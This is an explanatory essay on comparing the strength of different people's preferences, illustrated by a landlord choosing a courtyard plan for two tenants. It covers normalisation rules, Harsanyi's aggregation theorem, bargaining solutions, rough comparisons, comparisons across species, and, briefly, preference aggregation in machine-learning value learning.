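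The result depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If we measure it by the largest gap on any one option, the same argument supports the zero-one rule. If we add up the gaps, it supports equalising people's average distance from their median option. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

Their other argument uses the idea of voting power. Suppose the landlord gives Ana's utilities slightly more weight, knowing nothing about what the other tenants want. This helps her only if two plans are so close in total utility that the extra weight reverses their order. The chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between her utilities for the two plans, and so is her gain if it happens. Her expected gain is therefore proportional to the square of the gap.

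Over the six pairs of plans, the squared gaps average 0.485 for Ana and 0.667 for Ben. These averages are proportional to the variances, so equalising expected gains gives equal variance again. If we counted only the chance of a reversal, we would equalise the average gap instead, and W would win by 1.97 to 1.60. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord find it more natural to count the gain as well, and they favour equal variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support.

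The voting argument measures each person's gain in units that the rule itself sets. It shows that equal variance is consistent with its own standard of fairness, but not that Ana's gain would be as large as Ben's by any independent standard.

### Which options belong on the list

Now suppose the landlord prints W in both blue and black ink and lists the two drawings as separate plans. Nobody cares about the ink. Ana's average rises to 0.41 and her standard deviation to 0.482, so *a* = 2.07. Ben's average falls to 0.4 and his standard deviation to 0.490, so *b* = 2.04. W's total is 2.07 and X's is 0.05 × 2.07 + 2.04 = 2.14, so W loses under equal variance because it is listed twice.

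Duplicates have the opposite effect under the mean-to-best rule. A second copy of W narrows X's lead to 1.75 against 1.69, and a third puts W ahead by 2.03 to 1.60. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on these rules with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, compares their properties in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*. Of the rules he considers, only zero-one is unaffected by duplicates, because copying an option changes neither the best option nor the worst.

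Armstrong also worries that equal variance is sensitive to irrelevant information. Suppose Ana cares only about what the landlord does in wet years and Ben only about what he does in dry ones, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The rule calculates each person's variance across every policy the landlord could follow. Now suppose that in dry years the landlord also sees whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, with equal chances. Neither Ana nor Ben cares about the star, but the landlord could now act differently depending on its color. Many of these new policies give Ben a mixture of good and bad results, so his variance halves while Ana's stays the same. Equal variance then multiplies Ben's numbers by a further √2, or about 1.4.

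Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord deal with duplicates by weighting the options. If the two drawings of W split the quarter of the total weight that one drawing had before, Ana's and Ben's variances return to their original values and W wins. The weights come from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the set of probabilities she would assign to facing various options before she had any evidence. These probabilities don't change as she learns more, so the comparison between theories, or people, stays fixed.

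People may have different priors, so a group would have to use a single set. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reply that adding up preferences already requires this when people disagree about probabilities. But the choice of weights can decide the result, even though how likely a plan seemed at the outset isn't a fact about how much Ana or Ben wants anything. Giving W 40 percent and the other plans 20 percent each has the same effect as listing W twice, so X wins.

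A rule can also be narrow or broad. A narrow rule normalises afresh in every decision. When there are only two options, it gives everyone with a preference the same gap between the options, so the decision becomes a majority vote. In the original choice between the garden and the workshop, Ana and Ben would tie under every rule in the table. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also prove that narrow rules can produce cycles, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Here is their example with ten tenants.

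| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tenants | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Three tenants | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Three tenants | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the landlord offers two options at a time, B beats A by seven to three, C beats B by seven to three, and A beats C by six to four. If he instead normalises once over all three options, every tenant's scores have the same spread. The totals are then 9 for A, 10 for B and 11 for C, so C wins.

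A broad rule normalises once across all the decisions that might arise, so it can count the courtyard as mattering more to Ana than to Ben. If the gap between the two plans is a fiftieth of Ana's standard deviation over everything she might face, and a five-hundredth of Ben's, her preference counts ten times as much as his. This fits the landlord's evidence that Ben would use a workshop only once or twice a summer. But to apply the rule, the landlord must know how the courtyard compares with everything else in both tenants' lives. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that broad rules are hard to use, and say they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for reaching one.

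### Starting from a random policy

Armstrong preferred the mean-to-best rule. He reasons that someone with a single utility function tries to move the world from what a random policy would produce to what the best policy would produce, so the distance between the two has a meaning that the distance to the worst outcome lacks. He adds that counting the worst outcome might encourage extortion, since a threat could work by making that outcome worse.

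In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong still likes this intuition but doubts that "a random policy" is well defined. A machine that types at random may choose one option more often than another simply because its command is shorter. It is also unclear whether an option that leads to twenty further choices should count once or twenty times. And a random policy includes actions that nobody involved would consider sensible.

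He proposes replacing it with a random dictator, a policy of picking one person at random and doing whatever is best for that person. He then divides each person's numbers by the difference between the value of her best option and the value she could expect from the random dictator. Duplicate options no longer matter, because the method doesn't require counting options.

In the courtyard example, the result depends on whether Ben, as dictator, would choose X or Y, which he likes equally. If he would choose X, Ana can expect (1 + 0.05)/2 = 0.525, which is 0.475 below her best, so *a* = 2.105. Ben can expect 0.5, so *b* = 2, and W and X tie at 2.105. If Ben would choose Y, Ana can expect only 0.5, so *a* is also 2, and X wins by 2.1 to 2.

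A more serious problem, according to Armstrong, is that people who agree with each other gain influence twice. Suppose nine tenants have the same favourite plan and a tenth has a different one. Each plan is worth 1 to those who favour it and 0 to the others. Each of the nine can expect 0.9 from the random dictator, so the rule divides their utilities by 0.1. The tenth can expect 0.1, so the rule divides hers by 0.9. Each of the nine then has nine times her influence, and they also outnumber her nine to one. Armstrong considers some repairs but reports that they make the result change abruptly in certain cases.

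### Measuring strength or sharing out influence

If everything Ben wants came to matter a thousand times less to him, he would still accept the same gambles, so the landlord would write down the same numbers and each of these rules would give Ben the same influence as before. A fixed budget of votes implicitly has the same effect. Under broad rules, Ben can count as caring little about the courtyard, but only if he counts as caring correspondingly more about something else.

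Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord distinguish three things that a normalisation might be for:

- It might state how strong people's preferences really are.
- It might limit the influence of people whose preferences really are stronger. Their example is a "utility monster", whose preferences are so strong that they would otherwise outweigh everyone else's.
- It might provide a common scale for a fair agreement when no fact settles whose preferences are stronger.

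They don't choose between these aims, and they disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how moral theories really compare.

Equal say justifies limiting or sharing influence much better than it justifies a claim about the strength of people's preferences. "One person, one vote" is a reasonable principle, but nobody infers from it that all voters care equally. Equal say is easier to defend for people than for moral theories, because a decision can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. The landlord could tell Ben that both tenants had the same influence and W came out ahead. He couldn't add that Ana cares more, because the rule would have produced the same result if Ben had cared a thousand times more about everything.

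The zero-one rule also treats someone who cares little about everything abruptly. If Ben is indifferent between the four plans, he has no influence and W wins. If he comes to prefer X and Y to the others by the smallest possible amount, the rule stretches that preference across the whole scale and X wins. Someone who wants to give weight to strength should find this unacceptable, but someone who wants to share influence equally might compare it to an election, in which a voter with a slight preference still casts a full vote.

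These rules can still estimate strength when there is separate evidence that people are about equally sensitive overall. But that evidence then justifies the comparison, and the rule only works out the details.

### Counting noticeable steps

Another approach uses a common unit and lets the number of units differ from person to person. In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, which he treated as equal for everyone. According to *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025), he thought that competition sometimes fails to settle the terms of a bargain, and that an arbitrator should then choose the terms with the greatest total utility. The arbitrator would need a common unit to calculate that total.

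*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) argues that people's choices reveal units for comparing the strength of their preferences. The unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that someone detects reliably, which psychologists usually take to mean 75 percent of the time. Ana can't tell coffee with no sugar from coffee with one grain, or one grain from two, so she is indifferent at each step. But she isn't indifferent between no sugar and two spoonfuls. In the model, she prefers one option to another only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold, δ. Multiplying her utilities by ten also multiplies δ by ten, so the number of δ-sized steps between two options stays the same.

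To apply this rule to the courtyard, the landlord needs information that isn't in the table. Suppose he finds 40 noticeable steps between Ana's worst and best plans and 20 between Ben's. Ana's utilities become 40, 2, 0 and 0, and Ben's become 0, 20, 20 and 0. W beats X by 40 to 22. If Ben also had 40 steps, X would beat W by 42 to 40. Unlike the earlier rules, this one can give less weight to people who care little about everything, if they also have fewer steps.

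Argenziano and Gilboa support the rule with a condition called Consistency, under which the group prefers a change to only one person's goods exactly when that person does. A change too small for Ana to notice is therefore too small to matter to the group. Her smallest noticeable gain is then equal to the group's, as is Ben's, so the two gains count equally. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that the group must then add up everyone's noticeable steps, at least when comparing outcomes that are a whole number of steps apart for each person.

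The rule fits some common judgements. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres between a parking space and the door, while another driver doesn't, which supports reserving the nearest space for the disabled driver. An extra dollar makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but probably not to someone who spends $500 a day.

Wine is a harder case. A connoisseur notices more steps between a fine wine and an ordinary one than a novice does, so the rule gives him the fine bottle. This seems unfair, especially if he developed his taste because he could afford good wine. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that the novice could learn. Giving her some of the good wine now might produce more noticeable steps in total over several years, because two people would then appreciate it. That may change who gets the bottle, but it doesn't help a novice who will never learn.

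A deeper problem is that a noticeable step may not be the same amount of caring for everyone. If Ana and Ben want a garden equally, but Ana chooses more consistently between nearly identical gardens, she would have more steps than Ben. The count partly reflects how attentive and decisive people are, and the model can't separate this from how much they want the garden.

Consistency also applies less widely than it appears to. Ng, who derived a similar rule in 1975, points out that consistency assumes people care only about their own private goods. If Ben minds what Ana has, the group shouldn't automatically adopt her preference when only her goods change. The condition also doesn't cover shared goods, such as a courtyard. Ng suggests holding everyone else's utility fixed instead of their goods. This extends the argument to the courtyard, but he accepts that people's consumer choices are then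 not enough to establish the result.

### An absolute scale for some people

Luce (2010), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility for 2 of 3 types of people*, claims that some people's choices fix the unit of their utility without any normalisation. He adds to the usual gambles the possibility of receiving two things together, such as a cheque and a bill in the same post. His formula for the utility of getting both *x* and *y* is:

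*U*(*x* and *y*) = *U*(*x*) + *U*(*y*) + δ*U*(*x*)*U*(*y*)

Here δ is 1, 0 or −1, depending on the type of person, rather than a threshold. If δ is 0, doubling all the utilities leaves the formula true, so the unit is arbitrary as usual. If δ is 1 or −1, doubling them multiplies the last term by four and the others by two, so the formula no longer holds. Luce concludes that people of these two types have absolute scales, and that *x* has the same utility for Ana as *y* has for Ben when the numbers on their scales are equal.

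A choice between gambles with the same average reveals a person's type. In one of Luce's examples, the choice is between an even chance of 160 or 50 and an even chance of 140 or 70. Someone who prefers the wider gamble has a δ of 1, someone who prefers the narrower one has a δ of −1, and someone who is indifferent has a δ of 0. When Luce informally polled audiences at three talks, most academics seemed to be of type −1 and very few, if any, of type 0, though he calls for serious data.

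If receiving two sums of money is the same as receiving their total, the utility of £*x* for a person of type −1 is 1 − e^(−α*x*), where α is a positive number that varies between people. If α is 0.01 for Ana and 0.001 for Ben, £10 has the same utility for her as £100 has for him. Luce suggests that richer people would have a smaller α.

The utility of money in this formula can approach 1 but never exceed it, for both Ana and Ben, because δ is written as −1. If we double Ben's utilities and change his δ to −1/2, the formula still holds and he makes the same choices, but his limit is now 2. Luce starts from a formula that allows any value of δ and then chooses the unit that makes it 1 or −1. His scale is therefore absolute only once we decide to treat everyone's limit as equal, which is close to the decision behind the zero-one rule. Two people of type −1 could still have Jevons's thousandfold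 difference in sensitivity, and we couldn't tell from their choices.

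## Adding up preferences for welfare judgements

A landlord who has put his tenants' preferences on one scale still needs a reason to add the numbers. He could instead multiply them, or consider only the tenant who does worst. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians gave almost no argument for addition. Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone affected, but didn't explain why they should be added. Harsanyi gave an argument for addition in 1955.

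### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, concerns a planner who ranks options for a group, including gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. In its usual modern form, it has three premises:

- Each person's preferences over gambles follow expected utility theory.
- The planner's ranking of gambles follows it too.
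- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, the planner ranks it at least as high. If someone also finds it better, he ranks it higher. This is the Pareto condition.

By the theorem, the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. For two tenants, the planner values an option at *a* × (Ana's utility) + *b* × (Ben's utility) + a constant, where *a* and *b* are positive.

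To see why, we can describe every option by two numbers, Ana's expected utility and Ben's. If two options have the same pair of numbers, both tenants are indifferent between them, so the landlord must be indifferent too. His value for an option can therefore depend only on the pair. The garden gives Ana 10 and Ben 0, and the workshop gives them 0 and 6, so a coin toss between the two plans has the pair 5 and 3. Because the landlord follows expected utility theory, his value for the toss is halfway between his values for the two plans. Any plan that gives the tenants 5 and 3 for certain must have the same value. The same reasoning works for other odds and other plans, so an extra unit of utility for Ana always adds the same amount to the landlord's value, however much she and Ben already have. This means his value must be a weighted sum of their utilities. Both weights are positive because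 the Pareto condition requires him to welcome a gain to one tenant that leaves the other no worse off.

That last step needs the full Pareto condition. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, distinguish it from a weaker condition, which only requires the planner to be indifferent whenever everyone else is. The weaker condition still yields a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative, so a landlord who counted Ben's gains as losses would satisfy it. According to *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Harsanyi's original paper used a version based on indifference.

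The premises exclude any direct concern for equality. Suppose the tenants' utilities are on a common scale. One plan gives each tenant 5, and another uses a coin toss to give one of them 10 and the other 0. Each tenant values the two plans equally, so the landlord must as well, although the toss is certain to leave one tenant much worse off than the other. Greaves notes that anyone who values equality for its own sake has a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition for gambles. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Under expected utility theory, a landlord who thinks it equally good to favour Ana or Ben cannot think it better to toss a coin between them, even though the toss gives both a chance.

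Unanimity also matters less when it depends on mistakes. Suppose both tenants want to hire a certain builder because Ana is 90 percent sure he will plant a garden and Ben is 90 percent sure he will build a workshop. At least one of them is badly wrong. As Greaves reports, Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that people have authority over their own tastes but that their factual beliefs don't deserve the same deference.

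The theorem does not determine the size of the weights, even if we accept every premise. On the tenants' original scales, a landlord who gives them equal weight chooses the garden, while one who doubles Ben's weight chooses the workshop. Both meet all three conditions, as would a landlord who weighted his tenants by the rent they pay. We can write the result without weights only by rescaling each person's utilities to fit the planner's ranking, which builds the weights into the units. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), who defend the theorem's relevance to utilitarianism, also admit that they do not derive equal weights.

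Broome reads the theorem in the other direction. If we already know which outcomes are better overall, we can find the scales that make the sum match that ranking, and use them to work out how one person's good compares with another's. This may be a sound account of what a comparison means, but it doesn't help a landlord who wants to compare Ana's gain with Ben's to find out what is better overall.

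### Do the numbers measure welfare?

Sen and Weymark raised a different objection, which would hold even if everyone agreed on the weights. Harsanyi adds up utilities based on people's preferences between gambles, while utilitarians want to add up welfare. Differences in these utilities may not be proportional to differences in welfare.

In the case where Ben's original numbers are multiplied by 1.5, suppose again that Ana's 7.5 for the shed partly reflects a dislike of risk, and that the shed is only halfway between her worst and best options in how good it is for her. Suppose also that Ben's numbers match his welfare exactly.

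| | Garden | Shed | Workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's gamble-based utility | 10 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Ana's welfare | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Ben's utility and welfare | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Total with Ana's utility | 10 | 10.5 | 9 |
| Total with Ana's welfare | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The shed has the highest total utility but the lowest total welfare. The theorem could even support giving priority to people who are badly off, a view that utilitarians reject. If everyone's gamble-based utility is the square root of their welfare, raising one person's welfare from 0 to 1 adds as much to total utility as raising someone else's from 9 to 16.

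Harsanyi replied that if the planner ought to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, refusing to call them welfare only disguises the fact that the planner is a utilitarian. Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point, but had good reason to. On her account, Sen assumes that "how much better off" already had an exact meaning, independent of gambles, which the utilities might fail to match. She doubts that it did. She compares the problem to asking whether a cube-shaped package that is twice as big as another needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" refers to the length of a side, but if it refers to volume, a doorway about 1.26 times as wide is enough. Ordinary usage determines which package is bigger but not what "twice as big" means, so the question has no answer until somebody chooses a meaning.

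Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" had no fully determinate meaning before the 1940s. Utilitarians could say which of two lives was better for someone, but their use of the term didn't determine the ratios between differences in well-being. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to propose a precise meaning and to show that, given this meaning, overall good is a weighted sum of people's well-being. Physicists did much the same after Einstein, when textbook writers had to choose which of two quantities to call "mass" because earlier usage hadn't distinguished them.

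The reply is convincing about the label. Anyone who accepts the three premises must rank options by summed utilities, whatever we call them, so the serious disagreement is about the premises. In the example, a landlord who maximises expected welfare would give Ana a 70 percent chance of the garden instead of the shed, because an expected welfare of 7 is more than 5. He would do this although she would rather have the shed and Ben might not be affected. To defend the choice, he has to override her attitude to risk for her own good. Indeterminacy is harder to accept for anyone who finds it obvious that Ana can want the shed only half as much as the garden and still be cautious with gambles. People who compare differences in preference strength directly, without thinking about gambles, seem to mean something by it.

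Fleurbaey and Mongin try to close the gap formally. They assume that a utilitarian who ranks options by total welfare also satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, and show that the welfare numbers must then be gamble-based utilities. Sen can reject this assumption, since a utilitarian who cares only about welfare has no obvious reason to let people's fear of gambling affect his ranking. Mongin (1994) claimed only that at least one of Sen's main objections had an answer, and left several questions of interpretation open.

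In *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) considers two further replies. The first is that the planner should respect people's attitudes to risk, because otherwise society might take gambles that its members wouldn't. Pivato recognizes that this fails when the options are certain, as the three courtyard plans are, because Ana's fear of gambling shouldn't affect a choice that involves no gamble. His preferred reply gives each person an imaginary delegate who wants exactly what she wants but is neutral about risk. Adding up the delegates' gamble-based utilities gives the total that Sen asked for. But this requires us to know what Ana's preferences would be without her attitude to risk, which her choices between gambles don't reveal.

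### Bargaining instead of comparing

If no set of weights is justified well enough, the landlord could ask what Ana and Ben would agree to. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the option with the largest product of gains, where each person's gain is measured from what they would have if the talks failed. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product, so it doesn't change which option is chosen.

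Suppose the landlord will lock the courtyard if the tenants can't agree, and each tenant finds that as bad as their worst plan. On the original scales, the shed gives gains of 7.5 and 2, with a product of 15, while the garden and the workshop both have a product of 0. A lottery with a 75 percent chance of the shed and a 25 percent chance of the workshop does better. Its expected gains are 5.625 and 3, with a product of 16.875, the highest available.

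Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: rescaling a person's utilities makes no difference, no other option is better for both people, people in identical positions get identical gains, and removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last condition with the requirement that Ana must not end up with less when new options appear that don't raise the most Ben could get. Their rule gives both people the same share of the most they could each gain. Ana could gain at most 10 and Ben at most 6, so the rule selects a 71 percent chance of the shed and a 29 percent chance of the workshop, which gives each of them about 53 percent of their maximum.

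Both rules depend heavily on what happens if there is no agreement. Suppose Ben says he will practise the drums under Ana's window every evening unless they reach a deal. This would not make him worse off, but it would put her at −10. Or suppose the landlord says he will toss a coin between the garden and the workshop.

| If there is no agreement | Nash | Kalai and Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Locked courtyard | Shed 75%, workshop 25% | Shed 71%, workshop 29% |
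| Locked courtyard and drums | Shed 8%, workshop 92% | Shed 48%, workshop 52% |
| Coin toss | Shed 71%, workshop 29% | Shed 71%, workshop 29% |

The drums make the workshop much more likely under both rules, although neither tenant wants anything more or less than before. Both rules give more to a person who can do great harm while losing little herself, and less to someone who has no threat to make. The coin toss removes the reward for threats by giving both tenants an equal chance of dictating the outcome, but this is another way of dividing influence and needs its own defence.

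Bargaining can also give the needier person less. Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide £100 and get nothing if they can't agree. Ben's utility is the number of pounds he receives. Ana is poor, so the first few pounds matter most to her, and her utility is the square root of the number she receives. Nash's rule gives her about £33 and Ben about £67. She gets less because she is less willing to risk getting nothing.

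We can still describe Nash's result as a weighted sum. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 1.875, the shed and the workshop tie at 11.25, ahead of the garden at 10, so every lottery between the two has the highest possible total. Because these lotteries tie, the sum gives the tenants no reason to pick 75 percent in particular. The weight also comes from the bargaining position and doesn't measure how much Ben cares. Bargaining rules are a reasonable model of what people with given fallbacks would accept. They avoid comparing strengths of preference, but they make the outcome depend on bargaining positions instead.

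### When comparisons are rough

The landlord may know something about the weights without knowing them exactly. Sen (1970) noted in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that earlier writers had treated welfare as either fully comparable between people or not comparable at all. He developed a continuum of assumptions between the two.

Suppose the evidence shows that one unit on Ben's scale is worth between half a unit and two units on Ana's. For any change that benefits Ana and harms Ben, we can calculate the net gain in Ana's units at both extremes.

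| Ana gains | Ben loses | Net gain if his unit is worth half | Net gain if his unit is worth twice | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | Good |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | Open |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −3.5 | Bad |

In general, the change is good if her gain is more than twice his loss and bad if her gain is less than half his loss. Otherwise, it remains open whether the change is good or bad.

"Open" doesn't mean the change is exactly as good as doing nothing. If Ana gained 3.5 instead of 3, the net gain would lie between −0.5 and 2.5, so the question would still be open. But the new change is plainly better than the old one, and a landlord who treated both as exactly as good as doing nothing would have to treat them as equally good.

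Rough comparisons can rule out some options even when they can't identify the best one. If the multiplier on Ben's original numbers lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the workshop never has the highest total. The garden has the highest total when the multiplier is below 1.25, and the shed does when it is above 1.25. The landlord can discard the workshop and then choose between the other two on another basis, such as cost.

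Pivato proves that any ranking of gambles for a group must agree with whatever the rough comparisons already settle under addition, provided the ranking respects unanimous comparisons, ignores which person occupies which position, and treats probabilities as expected utility theory does. Such rankings can differ only about the cases left open. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, starts directly from rough comparisons of gains and losses, and ranks a change by whether its total is positive on every set of utilities that fits them.

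Many important policies don't need more precision than this. In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) gives the examples of moving wealth from the very rich to the very poor, paying for emergency medicine, and quarantining a few people to protect millions from a plague. The method is much weaker when the people affected are similar and have similar amounts at stake. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026) extend the approach to disagreements about inequality. They rank outcomes using a set of possible formulas, each giving some degree of priority to the worse off, so people who disagree about how much priority is right can still accept part of the ranking.

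Having many people involved can also help, if the landlord's errors about them are independent. Suppose 100 people each gain 3, measured in a common unit, and 100 others each lose 2 on their own scales, where each person's unit is worth between half and twice the common unit. The net gain could be anywhere from −100 to 200. But if each loser's unit is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others, the high and low values mostly cancel, and the total loss will almost certainly be close to 250, which is less than the gain of 300. If a shared cause has made the landlord misjudge all the losers in the same direction, the errors don't cancel and the range stays as wide as before.

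### Deciding who gets a contested item

Some decisions only require the landlord to know who wants a thing more. Gerasimou's proposal treats a difference as stronger if it ranks higher in a person's own ordering, and this leads to a rule for giving each person one indivisible item.

The rule begins with Pareto efficiency, which discards an allocation if another is better for someone and worse for nobody. Several allocations usually survive, and some differ only because two people have swapped items. Both people prefer the same item, and Gerasimou gives it to the person who ranks the improvement higher. One allocation dominates another if every such swap between them favours the first or is neutral, and at least one favours the first. Gerasimou calls an allocation intensity-efficient if it is Pareto efficient and undominated.

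In the football example, a third fan values the three matches at $20, $30 and $50, so the third ticket is easy to assign. The other two fans both prefer the first match to the second. Maximizing the total dollar value gives Fan 1 the first match, for a total of $2,090, compared with $1,650 if the two fans swap. Gerasimou's rule gives Fan 2 the first match instead, because the gap between the first two matches ranks higher for Fan 2 than for Fan 1. In another of his examples, with four people and four items, the rule narrows four Pareto-efficient allocations to one.

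The rule doesn't weigh one swap against another, so if moving from one allocation to another helps the keener person in one pair and the less keen person in a second pair, neither allocation dominates. This caution suits the data, because ranks don't show how large the two mistakes would be. The drawback is that, although Gerasimou proves that an intensity-efficient allocation always exists for three people and three items, with four or more, allocations can dominate one another in a cycle, so that none is intensity-efficient. People may also have a reason to misreport. Gerasimou extends a standard procedure in which people choose in random order and nobody can gain by lying about which items she prefers. In the extended version, someone can gain by lying about how strongly she prefers them.

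### When strength seems the wrong guide

Even if every comparison were exact, many people would object to a planner who chose whatever gave the highest total. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a utility monster, a being that gains so much from every sacrifice other people make that utilitarianism would require them to give it everything. If a new tenant would gain 1,000 units from having a whole building, and everyone else in it would lose 900 units combined, this planner would evict the others.

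A utilitarian can accept this and say that we find it repellent because we can't imagine a gain that large. Giving priority to the worse off makes the conclusion rarer, since the monster soon becomes the best-off person, but a large enough gain may still outweigh that priority. Capping everyone's influence by a normalisation blocks the monster completely, but it also ignores real differences in strength. For someone who bases welfare on preferences, a monster is a person to whom the chosen scale gives an enormous unit, so we should first ask what evidence supports that unit. The rough evidence people have about each other seldom supports one so large. This makes the monster a poor reason to ignore strength in ordinary cases, though it remains a fair test of the principle.

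A more practical worry is that deprivation can shape preferences. In his Nobel lecture, Sen says that destitute people, exploited labourers and housewives in deeply unequal societies may adjust their desires to what seems feasible and take pleasure in small achievements. A planner who measures how much they want schooling or wages of their own might find only a weak desire and conclude that they lose little by going without. Sen would judge advantage partly by what people are able to do and be. John Rawls judged it by resources that are useful whatever a person's aims, but Sen notes that people differ in how well they can turn resources into a good life.

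This avoids relying on a desire that hardship has weakened, but it brings back a version of the original problem. Pivato cites Arrow's observation that a planner who looks at health, freedom, wealth and friendship must combine them into one index and explain why that index suits people with very different goals. Another reply is to keep preferences but correct them, by asking what the housewife would want if she were well informed and had real alternatives. This is sensible where we can find out, for instance from women who have left similar circumstances, but dangerous when the planner substitutes his own preferences.

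Schooling may also change what she wants, which raises the question of whether her preferences before or after it should count. Pivato answers that we should compare how well off she would be in each condition, rather than let either set of preferences decide. He treats this as a comparison between two different people, even though they share a body and a name.

Expensive tastes cause the opposite problem. Suppose Ana gets one unit of satisfaction from every £1 of plain food, and Ben, who can enjoy only fine food, gets one unit from every £10. A planner with £100 who maximises total satisfaction gives it all to Ana. One who equalises satisfaction gives her about £9 and Ben about £91. If Ben cultivated his taste deliberately, most people would resist subsidising him, but they would also resist letting him starve. If he needs the costly food because of an illness, giving him more seems right.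 His preference could be equally strong in both cases, so the difference must come from something else, such as whether he is responsible for his need.

Adding up preferences also lets many weak preferences outweigh a strong one. If 1,000 passers-by would each lose 0.01 units from the sight of a ramp, their total loss of 10 outweighs a gain of 9 to the one tenant who can't get into the building without it. Leximin avoids this, but only by putting the worst-off person's smallest interest ahead of the interests of any number of others. A planner could instead ignore losses below some threshold, but would then have to ignore them even when they fall on a billion people. Weighting people by power is harder to defend. Harsanyi's premises permit it, as the example of the landlord who weights tenants by rent shows, so utilitarians need a further condition that it makes no difference who is who.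 That condition rules out such weighting only if people's utilities are in a common unit. Otherwise, the landlord can always deny favouring the tenants who pay more and claim that they simply have larger units.

### Comparing very different beings

The zero-one rule gives odd results when it is applied to more than people. A bacterium swims toward sugar and away from acid. If that counts as preferring sugar, the rule gives the bacterium's preferences the same range as a human being's. One human body contains trillions of bacteria, so under this rule, killing them with an antibiotic to save a person's life would be a moral catastrophe.

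One could plausibly reply that bacteria have no preferences, but this requires a line somewhere between bacteria and people, and "having preferences" seems to be vague in the way that "bald" is. Worms, bees and chickens show more and more of what we associate with wanting something, and no single extra neuron obviously turns a reflex into a preference. The zero-one rule would give a creature just above the line as much weight as a person and a creature just below it no weight at all.

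We could instead let the weight rise gradually, so that a creature that only partly qualifies as having preferences gets part of a full weight. This removes the jump, but it confuses how clearly a creature has preferences with how strong they are. A borderline case might in principle involve a strong wish. We could also treat vagueness as we would a rough comparison, and accept only verdicts that hold for every reasonable place to draw the line. But if some reasonable lines include bacteria and others don't, the case of the antibiotic stays open, which is hard to take seriously. The method is useful only after we have excluded some lines on other grounds, for example because nothing in a bacterium could plausibly amount to caring.

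Chickens are a more serious case, because many people think chickens can suffer but are very unsure how much that suffering matters. If we average over the possibilities, the result depends on the choice of unit. Suppose a chicken is equally likely to count for 0.01 of a human or for one human.

| | If a chicken counts for 0.01 | If a chicken counts for 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a chicken in human units | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
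| Value of a human in chicken units | 100 | 1 | 50.5 |

In human units, a chicken is worth 0.505 humans on average. In chicken units, a human is worth 50.5 chickens on average. If we can spare either ten chickens or one person the same injury, sparing the chickens is 5.05 times as valuable in human units, but sparing the person is 5.05 times as valuable in chicken units. Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which a similar mistake seems to show that it is always better to swap one sealed envelope of money for another.

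The same thing can happen between neighbours. If Ben's unit is equally likely to be worth half or twice as much as Ana's, it is worth 1.25 of hers on average. But hers is also worth 1.25 of his on average, so each seems to care more than the other.

Averaging in human units assumes that a human matters equally whichever possibility is true, so all the uncertainty is about the chicken. Averaging in chicken units fixes the chicken's value instead. Taking the geometric mean gives consistent answers in either unit, with a chicken worth 0.1 humans and a human worth 10 chickens. But this consistency doesn't show that 0.1 is right, and the geometric mean is not an expected value.

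A better reason for using human units is that people know from their own experience what it is like for something to matter to them, and can then ask how much of this a chicken shares. This argument works well if we are unsure about chickens, such as whether they feel pain as sharply as we do, but less well if we are unsure what makes any preference strong. Suppose the figure of 0.01 comes from a theory based on neuron counts, and the figure of 1 from a theory based on a preference's share of a creature's attention. We can't tell from either theory whether a human's pain would matter as much if the other were true, so the human unit may not be the same in both.

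Some choices don't depend on the unit. Sparing 200 chickens is better than sparing one person whether a chicken counts for 0.01 or for 1, because the chickens total 2 human units in the first case and 200 in the second. Sparing one person is at least as good as sparing one chicken in both cases. Only choices in between, such as the one involving ten chickens, require a decision about what to hold fixed.

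## Inferring strength of preference from human choices in machine learning

Value learning means inferring what people want from their choices, ratings or words, so that a machine can act on it. When developers train one AI system on the choices of hundreds of people, the training method sets the multiplier on each person's preferences. Unlike a landlord comparing the preferences of two tenants, the developers may not notice which multipliers they have used.

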